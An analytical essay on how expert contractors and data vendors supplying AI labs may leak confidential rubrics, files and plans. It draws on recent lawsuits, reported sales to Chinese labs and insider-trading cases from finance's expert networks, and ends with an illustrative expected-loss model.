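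Apple, which sued OpenAI on 10 July, seems to have much better evidence than xAI had. It alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop and used a bug to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI, and that an OpenAI executive asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" for "show and tell." These allegations are unproven, but they describe OpenAI seeking out secrets, which xAI couldn't show. A lab whose contractor leaked to a rival would need similar evidence, which would be hard to find if the contractor and the rival had only talked on the phone.

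Proving that a rival used what it received may be even harder. In an earlier case about self-driving cars, an expert witness for the company WeRide said that a competitor could not have developed its technology independently in ten weeks, and the court found this persuasive enough to grant an early injunction. A few hundred stolen rubrics would probably not leave similar evidence, because AI labs release better models all the time and even a model's developers can rarely tell which training task produced which improvement.

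Li is in a much worse position than OpenAI. xAI is suing him separately, and he has faced an FBI investigation. He denies wrongdoing. As Tishler points out, anything he says in the civil case could help prosecutors, but silence could count against him there. A contractor who knew this would have good reason to be careful in an interview with a rival lab, though the lab itself has less reason as long as it doesn't ask for secrets or use them.

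### Projects that end overnight

Fear of losing work can't deter someone who has already lost it. When Mercor ended Musen, its Instagram-tagging project for Meta, several contractors told Business Insider they had recently heard it would last until the end of the year. The replacement project, Nova, paid 24% less, so earning the same as in a 40-hour week on Musen would take 52.5 hours. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" without saying which part was wrong, and the company said it makes clear that such work is temporary.

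One contractor told Forbes, "You don't just dump thousands of people," as quoted in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Another, who took the Nova job, said people had wanted to boycott it but couldn't afford to.

Musen was low-paid generalist work, so it isn't direct evidence of how doctors or lawyers would react. But expert projects can also stop without warning. When a project stops, workers lose the future pay that was supposed to keep them loyal, just as they get a reason to be angry. A company can cut off their access at once, as xAI did when it dismissed its generalist tutors, but workers keep whatever they have copied or remember.

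Research on spies offers only modest support for the idea that grievance leads to leaks. In Herbig's study, a conflict at work or with someone close was the apparent trigger for about 8% of offenders, which is probably an undercount. But Herbig didn't study the many employees who have grudges and never leak anything, and estimating the risk from an angry contractor would require knowing how many such employees there are.

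The aggrieved contractors whose actions are public mostly talked to journalists or went to court. Someone on the Musen project showed Business Insider the email that ended it, and others described their tasks. These were leaks, but they gave rivals nothing to train models on. Anyone who sold Meta's guidelines in revenge would have kept quiet about it.

Contractors have also sued over their employment status. A lawsuit filed in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims from people who had worked for it in California.

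These lawsuits make it riskier for vendors to watch contractors closely. The complaint against Scale cited software that took periodic screenshots as a sign that Scale controlled its workers as an employer would, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel represents workers in such cases and has an interest in encouraging them, but the records that would help a vendor trace a leak could still help a contractor prove that they were an employee.

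Many experts are training systems that may replace them, which could be another grievance. The contractors Tangermann quotes sound more resigned than vengeful. Katie Williams, the video editor, joked that she was training AI to take her job someday. Peter Valdes-Dapena, the car journalist, said that AI wouldn't stop if he did. Sara Kubik, a lawyer, said the work had taught her AI's limitations. But these three were willing to give a newspaper their names, and the angriest contractors may not have been.

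### The crowdworker abroad

A crowdworker in Nairobi has little reason to fear an American lawsuit. Tishler told The New York Times that it would be "very challenging" to use American courts against Chinese companies that copy American models. Suing a person with few assets is even less worthwhile. Many experts are also hard to sue, since about a fifth of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025, some 6,000 people, lived outside the United States.

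Losing an account may worry a crowdworker more than a lawsuit would. The Kenyan who gave up half his earnings to use a Canadian's Outlier account evidently valued access highly. But the threat of losing an account deters leaks only if honest workers can expect to keep theirs. Remotasks workers described late payments and accounts closed after complaints. People who expect that treatment whatever they do have less reason to follow the rules, as do experts whose projects disappear after two days.

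| Deterrent | Established expert in the US | Crowdworker abroad | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Possible if the lab can prove who leaked | Seldom practical | Statute and court cases |
| Damage to career | Severe if the leak becomes known | Slight outside the platform | Conjecture |
| Loss of the account | Minor for some, most of their income for others | Often serious, unless they can open another | Reported pay and a few interviews |
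| Chance of getting caught | Low for shared files and conversations | Low, and lower still on a rented account | Mostly conjecture, since undiscovered leaks leave no record |

An established professional is probably harder to tempt into leaking than a crowdworker, mainly because they have a career to lose. An unemployed expert whose project has just ended may be an exception, since they could have less to lose than a crowdworker with a steady account.

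## What follows from experts' ties to other employers and rival labs?

A professional who would never sell a rubric may still use what they learned on one lab's project when they work on another's. Most expert contractors probably have other work. Those at Mercor average six or seven hours a week, which leaves time for a main job or for other vendors. Some, like the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, move between several platforms within months.

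Secrets can leak through experts' ties to other employers and rival labs without anyone intending harm. Employers are at risk as well as labs, because experts also bring their employers' files into labs. A vendor that serves several labs can pass one customer's plans to another.

### Working for two rivals

A contractor doesn't need many projects to end up serving competitors. Suppose that five labs buy equal amounts of data work and that contractors land on projects at random. Then:

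chance that two projects serve different labs = 1 − 5 × (1/5)² = 80%

If one lab bought half of the work and the other four shared the rest equally, the chance would still be 69%. Vendors don't assign people at random and may keep a good team on the same customer's work, so the true figure could be lower. But the chance must be high for someone who changes vendors as often as Fowler did.

Contractors often can't tell that they have a conflict of interest, because vendors rarely name the customer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that the former content marketer received her second offer from Mercor on a Sunday evening, a few days after her first project ended, and that the onboarding call was to start 45 minutes after she signed the contract. That left very little time for anyone to ask whether the new client competed with the old one, and she wouldn't have known the answer.

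Mercor could check for conflicts between its own two customers, but it wouldn't know which labs a contractor had served through Surge or Turing, because those vendors also keep their customers' names secret. A law firm can check a new client against a list of its old ones, but nobody in data work has a full list of the labs a contractor has served. Telling contractors who the customer is would help them notice conflicts, but they could then leak the customer's name.

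It is also hard for vendors to forbid outside work. A contractor who gets six hours a week on a project that could end at any time can't reasonably give up other clients, and a ban would make the contractor look more like an employee.

An expert's main job is usually less of a worry for the lab than a second data project, because a hospital or law firm doesn't train frontier models and has little use for a stolen rubric. Software engineers are the main exception, since their employers may be building AI systems. It isn't publicly known how many people work for one AI developer while producing data for another.

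### What may an expert take along?

American law generally lets people take their skill and general knowledge from one job to the next. Without that rule, a radiologist who had written training data for one lab couldn't write any for another. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can't forbid someone to take a job. It can restrict what they do there only if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret, not merely because they know it.

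The finished rubric, however, normally belongs to the vendor or the lab under the contract, and it may also be a trade secret. Writing it out from memory is usually no safer legally than copying the file.

If Scale AI had kept the New Hampshire wiretapping task confidential instead of publishing it, it would be hard to say which parts its author could share with a second lab. Any competent defence lawyer in the state might think of *Glik v. Cunniffe*, so the author could tell the second lab that a good answer should cite it. It is less clear whether they could share the penalty for mentioning *State v. Gerring*. The penalty is ordinary legal knowledge if the author added it because they know the case is irrelevant, but it reveals something about one lab's model if they added it because that model kept bringing the case up.

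| What the expert knows | May they use it for a rival lab? |
|---|---|
| The law or medicine behind the criteria | Yes |
| How to write criteria that a reader can mark true or false | Generally yes |
| Which mistakes a lab's unreleased model keeps making | Generally no |
| The wording and weights of a confidential rubric | No |

An expert who writes a rubric may honestly not know which row a criterion belongs in. Reviewers often ask for changes, as they did in ProfBench, so the client's comments can shape much of the final version. A year later, the expert may remember a reviewer's point as their own professional opinion.

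Misuse is very hard to prove when an expert works for two labs. If a tax lawyer writes a rubric on partnership tax for each lab, the two rubrics will have a lot in common even if the lawyer is scrupulous, because the tax code is the same for both. To show misuse, the first lab would have to point to a shared feature that the law doesn't explain, such as an odd set of weights or a penalty for an error that only its own model made.

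Exact copies are easier to recognise, but somebody from the original company still has to see them. An engineer left the car-parts company Valeo for the chipmaker Nvidia in 2021, while the two firms were working on a joint project for Mercedes-Benz. Valeo's staff recognised their own source code, copied word for word, during a video conference, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). Nvidia settled the resulting lawsuit in December 2025, a month before the trial. Valeo might never have found out without the joint project, and staff at one AI lab have no such reason to look at another's training data.

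Much of the knowledge that experts take from one job to another is probably lawful to share and only mildly harmful to any one lab. If a lab spends months teaching doctors to write good rubrics, some of them will use the skill for its competitors, but the lab will also hire doctors its competitors have trained. The lab with the best methods loses more from this exchange than it gains, though.

### Files from past jobs

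In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake were asking contractors to upload real work from their current and previous jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI’s New Experiment* (2026), each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instruction, with the work the contractor had produced in response, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or code repository. OpenAI wanted the actual file instead of a summary, though it also accepted realistic invented examples.

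According to an internal document, OpenAI would use the tasks to measure its models' performance. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that the tasks were also for training. The difference matters to employers whose secrets might be in these files, because a model might reveal a secret to a stranger if it was trained on it, but not if it was only tested on it.

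OpenAI told contractors to remove personal information, confidential data and material such as unreleased product plans before uploading files, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing". If a contractor gave the tool the original file, rather than just asking for general advice on what to delete, OpenAI would receive the secrets before anyone had removed them.

Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that the lab was "putting a lot of trust in its contractors". Contractors would probably often misjudge what is confidential, because secrets aren't always labelled and can remain after the obvious edits. A consultant who deletes a client's name from a pricing model may leave the client's profit margins in the formulas, where a competitor in the same industry would recognise them. Outlook Business reports that legal experts had a similar worry about code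 and structured data.

Long files make this worse. Suppose a spreadsheet contains 20 details that should be removed, and a careful contractor has a 95% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the contractor will catch all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The contractor also has a reason not to search a file thoroughly for secrets, because OpenAI preferred long, complex work and every deletion makes a file less realistic and perhaps less likely to pass review. The employer knows best what is secret but takes no part in removing it. The vendor's reviewers can spot a name or phone number, but they can't easily recognise the secrets of a company they have never worked for. Submitting even a thoroughly cleaned file may break the contractor's agreement with an employer that owns the work.

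Outlook Business reported that it was unclear what audits or contractual protections OpenAI and Handshake had in place. Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI's legal position here looks weaker than in the xAI case, which depended on one job candidate's presentation. Asking thousands of professionals for actual work files is more active than listening to a candidate. But OpenAI explicitly told contractors to leave secrets out, which would help its defence.

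The request also conflicts with the confidentiality labs expect from contractors. Labs expect them to say nothing about a project, even to colleagues, but then invite them to decide for themselves which parts of another client's work they can share. Some contractors have done data work for other labs. Someone who has learned that an old file is fine to share once the names are removed might apply the same rule to a rubric. There is no known case of this, but a vendor that asks for files from past jobs should say clearly that it doesn't want files from other labs.

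Vendors can instead buy files from the company that owns them. In August, 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reported that Mercor was looking for startups that had failed or found a buyer, and that offers for their internal data reached hundreds of thousands of dollars. Mercor wanted code, emails, Slack messages, Google Drive files and material from Zoom meetings. The owner has agreed to such a sale, but the startup's customers and employees, whose secrets may be in the same files, might not have. According to eWeek, OpenAI considered buying data from businesses that had shut down but dropped the idea because it doubted that anyone could fully remove the personal information.

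### When a customer buys the vendor

Vendors learn more about labs than any contractor does, and ownership of a vendor can change quickly. In June 2025 Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI at a valuation of roughly $29 billion, according to Gizmodo. That gave Meta about half of a company that was producing training data for its competitors. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, also left to work for Meta.

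Reuters reported that month that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* attributes this to rival labs' fear that strategic and technical information would leak, and argues that neutrality has become "part of the product".

Nobody has shown that Meta received any of Google's material through Scale, but Google would have found it hard to rule this out. Scale's project managers knew what was wrong with Google's chatbot and what Google wanted to improve, and they could have revealed this in an ordinary conversation without sending a file. Google protected its future plans by leaving Scale, but Scale's staff could still remember the old ones.

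The episode helped the vendors that specialise in experts, since customers who left Scale needed another vendor. It also showed that a vendor can lose a very large customer over the mere possibility of a leak, which gives vendors a strong commercial reason to keep secrets. AI model developers accounted for 91% of Mercor's $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026). Mercor could not survive in its present form if it lost their trust.

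### The manager who changed sides

Scale sued Mercor three months after the Meta deal. The former executive in the lawsuit is Eugene Ling, once Scale's head of engagement management. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's claim that he saved the 100-odd documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. He had allegedly met Foody and talked with other Mercor staff about Scale's strategies and products.

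Particle.news' *Scale AI Sues Ex-Employee and Rival Mercor Over Alleged Theft* adds that, according to Scale, many of the downloads happened the day after the meeting with Foody. Scale also says that Ling pitched Mercor to an important client, "Customer A", before he left, and tried to recruit his colleagues. Axios reported that he joined Mercor in August 2025.

Mercor denies misusing anything. Ling apologised but says he had no bad intent. No judgment in Scale's favour is publicly known, and the timing of the downloads, though suspicious, doesn't show that Mercor used the documents. People who change jobs sometimes keep old files out of carelessness.

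The documents were mostly about customers, so they had a value to another vendor that they wouldn't have had to a lab. A plan for keeping Customer A might still reveal what Customer A intended to buy, which would be the customer's secret as well as Scale's. Ling was a manager, not a crowdworker or an expert contractor. Managers like him see many projects, and replacing anonymous raters with doctors doesn't reduce what those managers know.

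### Sales to Chinese labs

Vendors also sell training material to labs in China. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, in November 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, named nine firms in connection with such work: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by firm, and ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine sold RL environments.

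The evidence about Mercor is among the more specific. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested purchases, but it didn't identify the goods. In September, Mercor also published a guide in which it trained one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on 1,928 tasks and raised the model's score on a separate test from 16.11% to 27.29%. The guide would make a good advertisement, but it doesn't show a sale, because anyone can download and train an open model.

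The main claim about Surge comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It believes that Surge sold environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6.

Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year. The figure came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments.

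Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer questions from the New York Post in August, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), which put China's share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%. In December, after founders of Micro1 and Scale AI attacked Mercor over its Chinese business, Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had customers in China but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue. He also denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Mercor's critics compete with it for the same customers, so they stood to gain from the quarrel.

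Foody announced $2 billion in annualised revenue in July. If Mercor's figure of 1% is right, its share of the estimated $500 million is $20 million, or 4%. Either the other vendors sell far more to China than Mercor does, or the estimate is too high.

But revenue is a poor measure of what the buyer gets. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a commentary from Chinese state media, emphasises how small the 2% is. Even at $2,000 a task, $20 million would buy 10,000 tasks, about five times as many as Mercor used in its Qwen experiment. The share may also grow, since Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information.

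### When is a sale a leak?

Selling to a Chinese lab isn't in itself a leak. What matters is whether the goods contain another lab's secrets.

| What the second lab receives | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|
| A ready-made dataset that the vendor offers to several buyers | No |
| New tasks that draw on the vendor's general experience | Usually not |
| An environment adapted from one that another lab ordered | Yes, if it carries over that lab's confidential specifications or breaks an exclusive deal |
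| Another lab's exclusive tasks, test results or instructions | Yes |

The reported sales are hard to place in this table. Forbes described standard datasets that vendors can sell to many buyers, and those datasets belong in the first row. ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and an outsider can't tell what an adapted environment keeps from the original. Forbes also reported that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time testing training methods. If American labs' orders taught a vendor which kinds of task work well, a later buyer benefits somewhat from those labs' experiments without seeing any confidential files.

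Some people want the government to stop even the lawful sales. Dagher (2026) points out in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China but ignores data providers, and argues that it could use existing law against those providers. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors that seek US government contracts to give up their Chinese customers. Surge has had small contracts with the Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won government work in July 2026.

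A ban could increase the risk of leaks. A lab that can legally buy good tasks in law or coding has little reason to risk buying stolen ones, unless it wants to know something specific about a competitor. If the legal supply disappeared, stolen tasks would become more valuable, and so would contractors willing to sell them. The ban would be worth that risk only if it made Chinese labs' training considerably worse. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

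### Which of these ties came with the experts?

| Route | With crowdworkers | With experts |
|---|---|---|
| From one lab to another, through a contractor | Possible, but most workers had little to carry | Methods, model weaknesses and sometimes whole tasks |
| From an employer into a lab | Very rare | A deliberate source of material for some projects |
| From one lab to another, through the vendor | Already a serious risk | Still serious, and the files are easier to reuse |

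The main new risk from hiring experts is that confidential information will leak from their employers to labs. Someone labelling pedestrians and palm trees doesn't need documents from a previous job, but a lab that wants realistic banking tasks hires bankers because of what they have done at work. Most of the harm falls on banks, law firms and their clients, so a lab that counts only its own losses will miss it.

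Crowdworkers could also sign up with several platforms, and vendors withheld customers' names from them too. The same conflict of interest existed, but workers who compared replies for two labs rarely learned enough to help either lab. Experts' conflicts are more serious because experts understand more of what they see and are paid to apply that understanding elsewhere.

The shift to credentialed experts contributes least to the vendor's own conflicts of interest. Scale served competing labs when most of its workers were anonymous, and Meta's investment would have alarmed Google just as much if all of them had been anonymous. Separate teams for each customer can limit what contractors and junior managers pass on, whatever their qualifications, but they do much less to limit what an executive who oversees all the teams, or a new owner, could pass on.

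## What do finance's expert networks show about paid specialists and secrets?

Investment funds hired doctors and engineers by the hour long before AI labs did, and some of those specialists revealed secrets. Funds often find them through expert networks, firms that sell phone calls with industry insiders. Clients of one such firm often paid tens of thousands of dollars a year for access, and its consultants could earn hundreds of dollars per hour or per call, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Expert Networking Firm Sales Manager Sentenced in Manhattan Federal Court* (2011).

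In 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, confirmed that buying an expert's advice in this way is legal. But it is illegal to trade on significant unpublished information that someone disclosed in breach of a duty to keep it secret. For example, a fund can ask a neurologist how doctors choose between two treatments, but it can't trade on what the neurologist has learned from a confidential trial. Unfortunately, the doctor with the best-informed opinion of an experimental drug may be the one overseeing its trial.

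### The neurologist and the fund manager

Sidney Gilman, a professor of neurology at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored patients' safety in a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the companies Elan and Wyeth were developing together. He also consulted for an expert network at about $1,000 an hour. Through the network he met Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at CR Intrinsic, an affiliate of the hedge fund firm S.A.C. Capital. According to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* of March 2013, Gilman held 59 consultations with staff of the two firms between 2006 and 2009, 42 of them with Martoma, and earned about $108,000.

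Gilman had several reasons to keep quiet. Elan paid him about $79,000 for his work on the drug in 2007 and 2008, under a contract that made everything it told him confidential. The expert network trained him in securities law and reminded him repeatedly not to share unpublished information. The network's emails listed the drug as a topic he was "not allowed to discuss."

By 2007, Gilman was calling Martoma after committee meetings, sometimes within hours, to describe what he had just learned. They hid this from the network by inventing topics for their calls. Before a conversation about the drug's side effects, Gilman suggested telling the network they would discuss a Parkinson's treatment.

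Elan and Wyeth chose Gilman to present the full results at a conference on 29 July 2008. He learned them at Elan's offices on 15 and 16 July, and the next day he and Martoma talked for about an hour and 45 minutes. At Gilman's usual rate, the call would have cost $1,750. Gilman then sent Martoma the confidential 24-page presentation and its password.

The funds held more than $700 million of Elan and Wyeth securities. They began selling on 21 July, then bet that the price would fall. They accounted for more than a fifth of reported trading in Elan over the seven days before the announcement. The day after the announcement, Elan's shares fell about 42% and Wyeth's fell 12%. The SEC calculated that the funds made or saved about $275 million.

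The authorities brought charges in November 2012, more than four years later. The SEC (2012) announced that Gilman had cooperated, received a non-prosecution agreement and agreed to pay more than $234,000. Martoma, who had collected a $9.3 million bonus for 2008, got nine years in prison, one of the longest sentences ever for insider trading, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Ends Newman Relationship Test, But For How Long* (2017). CR Intrinsic and its affiliates paid about $601.7 million to settle with the SEC.

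Money doesn't explain Gilman's behaviour very well. His fees came to about 40 cents for every $1,000 the funds gained, and he could presumably have earned much of that from lawful calls. According to the SEC's complaint, Gilman came to see Martoma as a friend and pupil, which suggests another motive. His disclosures grew over time, from accounts of meetings to an email with specific figures and finally the whole presentation, so a check on his character in 2006 might have found nothing wrong.

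### What Primary Global's consultants sold

The SEC's 2011 charges concerned Primary Global Research, a California expert network whose consultants included technology company employees working for it without their employers' knowledge. The table combines the SEC's figures with those in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Technology Company Insiders Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court For Insider Trading* (2013).

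| Consultant | What they passed on | Consulting income | Known gain to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Longoria, AMD | Sales, prices, revenue and profit margins | More than $130,000 | About $2 million at one fund |
| Daniel DeVore, Dell | Sales forecasts, and the price and volume of purchases from suppliers | About $145,000 | No separate figure |
| Winifred Jiau, who had contacts at Marvell | Unpublished financial results | More than $200,000 | No separate figure |
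| Walter Shimoon, Flextronics | A supplier's revenue and Apple's plans | About $45,500, including $27,500 from another research firm | More than $750,000 at one fund |

Longoria sold information that he didn't get through his own job. He paid a friend in AMD's finance department for the quarterly revenue and margins, according to the SEC. Limiting each person's access to information is therefore less effective if colleagues will share what they can see.

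Shimoon disclosed that the next iPhone would have two cameras. *At Apple you can get fired for saying K48* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010) describes a call that the FBI recorded in October 2009, in which Shimoon allegedly gave out iPhone sales figures and mentioned the project that became the iPad, code-named K48. Apple's strict rule about the name did not stop someone who knew about the project from discussing it.

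National Law Review's *SEC Aggressively Targets Insider Trading and Expert Networks* reports that the SEC accused the network's employees of looking for experts willing to share inside information. James Fleishman, a sales manager who arranged calls knowing that some consultants would share it, went to prison for 30 months. Longoria and Shimoon, who had cooperated with prosecutors, got no further prison time. The SEC also charged a hedge fund and four managers and analysts over trades that made more than $30 million.

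Primary Global may have been unusual. The law firm Cravath noted that a senior SEC official seemed to accept that this was not how expert networks normally worked. We also can't tell from these cases how often experts leak. Gilman and the four consultants in the table are five people, while GLG, the largest network, has about a million experts, according to the trade association SIIA. But only some of those experts ever hold a secret worth selling, and prosecutors can charge only the people they find out about.

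### Rules that depend on honest answers

Expert networks now publish detailed rules. Guidepoint's *Summary of Key Rules* and GLG's *Compliance Policies* both forbid experts from discussing a current employer or consulting for its competitors. The table compares some of Guidepoint's rules with the earlier cases.

| Rule | Would it have covered the leak? |
|---|---|
| No discussion of a current employer | Yes for Longoria on AMD and DeVore on Dell |
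| No confidential information about an employer's customers or suppliers | Yes for Shimoon on Apple, if he admitted that the information was confidential |
| Members of a trial's safety board may not discuss it while it is running | Yes for Gilman, but his network had already forbidden the topic |
| Former finance staff must wait four months before discussing their old company | No, because the consultants didn't wait until they had left their jobs |

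Any of these rules would have been less likely to catch Jiau, because her information came from contacts at other companies. Bloomberg Law's *Trends in Insider Trading Investigations Part II* advises funds to avoid experts who advertise that kind of access, and to check an expert's employment history and past contracts before the first call.

GLG makes experts sign its terms again every year and asks them which subjects they can't discuss, so it can block projects on those subjects. Employers can register their own restrictions. A client's compliance staff can ask to approve calls in advance or set extra screening questions, according to GLG. An expert who ends a call because it has strayed into a forbidden subject still gets paid for the time. This is sensible, since losing the fee for ending a call would give an expert a reason to keep talking.

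These measures probably prevent many honest mistakes. They work much less well when the expert and the client both want to break the rules, because the network gets most of its information from them. Gilman's network had a record of his calls with Martoma, but the record listed false topics. Someone listening in might have caught the two men, but they could also talk without the network, and they did some of their business by email.

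There is no good measurement of how many leaks the rules have stopped, and the nearest evidence is about how well funds follow them. K&L Gates' *SEC's Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert* (2022) describes an SEC review that found investment advisers failing to log their calls with experts, review the notes or watch for related trades. Mondaq's *SEC's Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding MNPI-Related Compliance Issues* suggests that funds may have become less careful as the regulator paid less attention to expert networks. If so, funds had kept up the controls partly because they feared prosecution, and the controls hadn't become routine.

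GLG's compliance team has 70 people, or about one for every 14,000 experts. Software can check a job title against a list of banned employers, but a team that size can't listen to every call.

### Training leaves no trading record

An investor has to trade to profit from a tip, and each trade is recorded with a date, a size and an account. The SEC could compare S.A.C.'s sales with Gilman's phone calls and his calendar, which gave the drug's side effects as the purpose of a call on 13 July. The SEC was also looking hard for insider trading, and filed more than 170 cases of all kinds between October 2009 and November 2012. A lab that trains on a stolen rubric does so on computers it controls, and leaves no equivalent market record for a regulator to search.

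Stolen data work is also worth much less than inside information. One presentation was worth about $275 million to the funds within two weeks, while stealing a set of tasks as large as the one in Mercor's GLM 4.7 experiment would save a rival about $3.6 million at most. Leaks from data work are harder to discover than insider trading, but buyers have less reason to want them, and we can't tell from finance which difference matters more.

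The lower value is less reassuring than it seems, because the consultants received only a small part of what their information was worth. Shimoon risked prison for about $45,500, an amount that a company wanting another lab's rubrics could easily pay a contractor.

In 2023 Chinese authorities accused Capvision, an expert network, of helping foreign clients obtain secrets, an accusation that didn't depend on share trading. Global Times (2023) reported that a former senior researcher at a state-owned company had downloaded nearly 5,000 documents and passed on 18 commercial secrets, as well as state secrets and intelligence. He received six years in prison.

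Capvision made experts sign a clause that required confidentiality and made them bear the legal consequences. A police officer quoted in The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* thought experts lowered their guard because the firm looked law-abiding. Radio Free Asia's *China targets foreign-linked consultancy firm for ‘endangering national security’* reported the authorities' allegations that Capvision offered experts higher fees when they refused to answer, and told them to use analogies to answer sensitive questions indirectly. Capvision said in its prospectus that it paid experts without knowing what they discussed, according to South China Morning Post's *Capvision raids compound concern*.

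Most of this account comes from Chinese police and state media during a crackdown on consultancies, so it deserves some caution. But the prospectus supports the most important point for data work, which is that a network can have a signed promise from every expert and still not know whether they keep it.

### Whose secret, and who is asking?

Longoria and DeVore mostly sold their employers' secrets, whereas a data contractor's most sensitive knowledge usually belongs to a client. Some of the expert networks' rules are therefore hard to copy. GLG can look up an expert's employer in a profile, but data contractors often don't know which labs they have worked for.

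Finance has examples of leaked client secrets too. Elan was Gilman's client. Apple was a customer of Shimoon's employer, and the two companies had a confidentiality agreement that protected Apple. Much like a doctor who writes rubrics for an AI lab, Gilman had a main job elsewhere, a good hourly rate and a contract that forbade disclosure. His case is strong evidence that these don't guarantee silence, though it can't show how often they fail.

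Waiting periods are also poorly suited to AI data work. Guidepoint's four-month waiting period gives a company time to publish its quarterly results, after which the old figures have little value, but a rubric doesn't lose its value on a similar schedule.

Contractors on a data project face less direct temptation than experts on a network call, where the investor wants to hear as much as possible and the network earns money by arranging the conversation. A contractor who wants to sell a lab's secrets has to find a buyer first, though an expert network could accidentally provide one by introducing the contractor to an investor curious about the lab. If the investor traded shares on the information, the contractor could also face prosecution, whereas a rival lab that used it for training would not have made a trade. Hogan Lovells' *Second Circuit doubles down on insider trading liability for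 corporate outsiders* describes how a court upheld the conviction of an outside doctor who had agreed to keep a drug trial's information confidential.

AI data work most closely resembles finance's expert networks when secrets move from an expert's employer to a lab. Like an investor, the lab pays for professional knowledge and benefits if the expert reveals too much. GLG and Guidepoint don't let experts discuss their current employers, even in a phone call that leaves out the secrets, whereas OpenAI and Handshake asked for files from those jobs.

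## Is the total risk higher or lower with experts?

The cases from finance show that well-paid specialists under contract sometimes leak, but not how often. A lab comparing crowdworkers with experts has to weigh how often each group leaks against how much each leak costs. A short formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

expected yearly loss = N × p × v + q × V

N is the number of people with access to the lab's material, p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, and v is the average harm from a leak. In the second part, which covers theft from the vendor, q is the yearly chance that hackers get into the vendor's systems, and V is the harm if they do. The worked examples use invented inputs, chosen for easy arithmetic.

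### Fewer leaks, but costlier ones

| Invented workforce | People | Chance each leaks in a year | Harm per leak | Expected leaks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 20,000 | 0.5% | $2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| Small expert team | 2,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | 2 | $200,000 |
| Large expert team | 10,000 | 0.1% | $100,000 | 10 | $1,000,000 |

The expert team is a tenth the size of the crowd and each member is a fifth as likely to leak, but each leak does fifty times as much damage, so the total risk is the same.

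More generally, experts are safer if N × p × v is smaller for them than for the crowd. Writing e for experts and c for the crowd, and dividing both sides by the same terms, gives the break-even condition:

p_e ÷ p_c < (N_c × v_c) ÷ (N_e × v_e)

For the small team, the right-hand side is $40 million ÷ $200 million, so experts are safer only if their leak rate is below one-fifth of the crowd's. For the large team, the threshold falls to one twenty-fifth, which means fewer than one expert in 5,000 (0.02%) leaking per year. To keep the total risk the same, a vendor that spreads the same work over five times as many experts needs each of them to be one-fifth as likely to leak, unless each also sees less.

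Two teams with the same average annual loss can have very different losses in a given year. With about a hundred small leaks, the crowd costs the lab close to $200,000 every year. The small expert team would have no leaks in about 14% of years, and four or more, costing at least $400,000, in another 14%. A single year without leaks is therefore weak evidence that the experts can keep a secret.

### Adding a break-in at the vendor

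Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that hackers break into the vendor and do $20 million of harm. That adds $1 million to the expected loss, five times the amount on either side of the first comparison, and brings the total to $1.2 million. Halving the rate at which contractors leak would reduce the total by 8%, while halving the chance of a break-in would reduce it by 42%.

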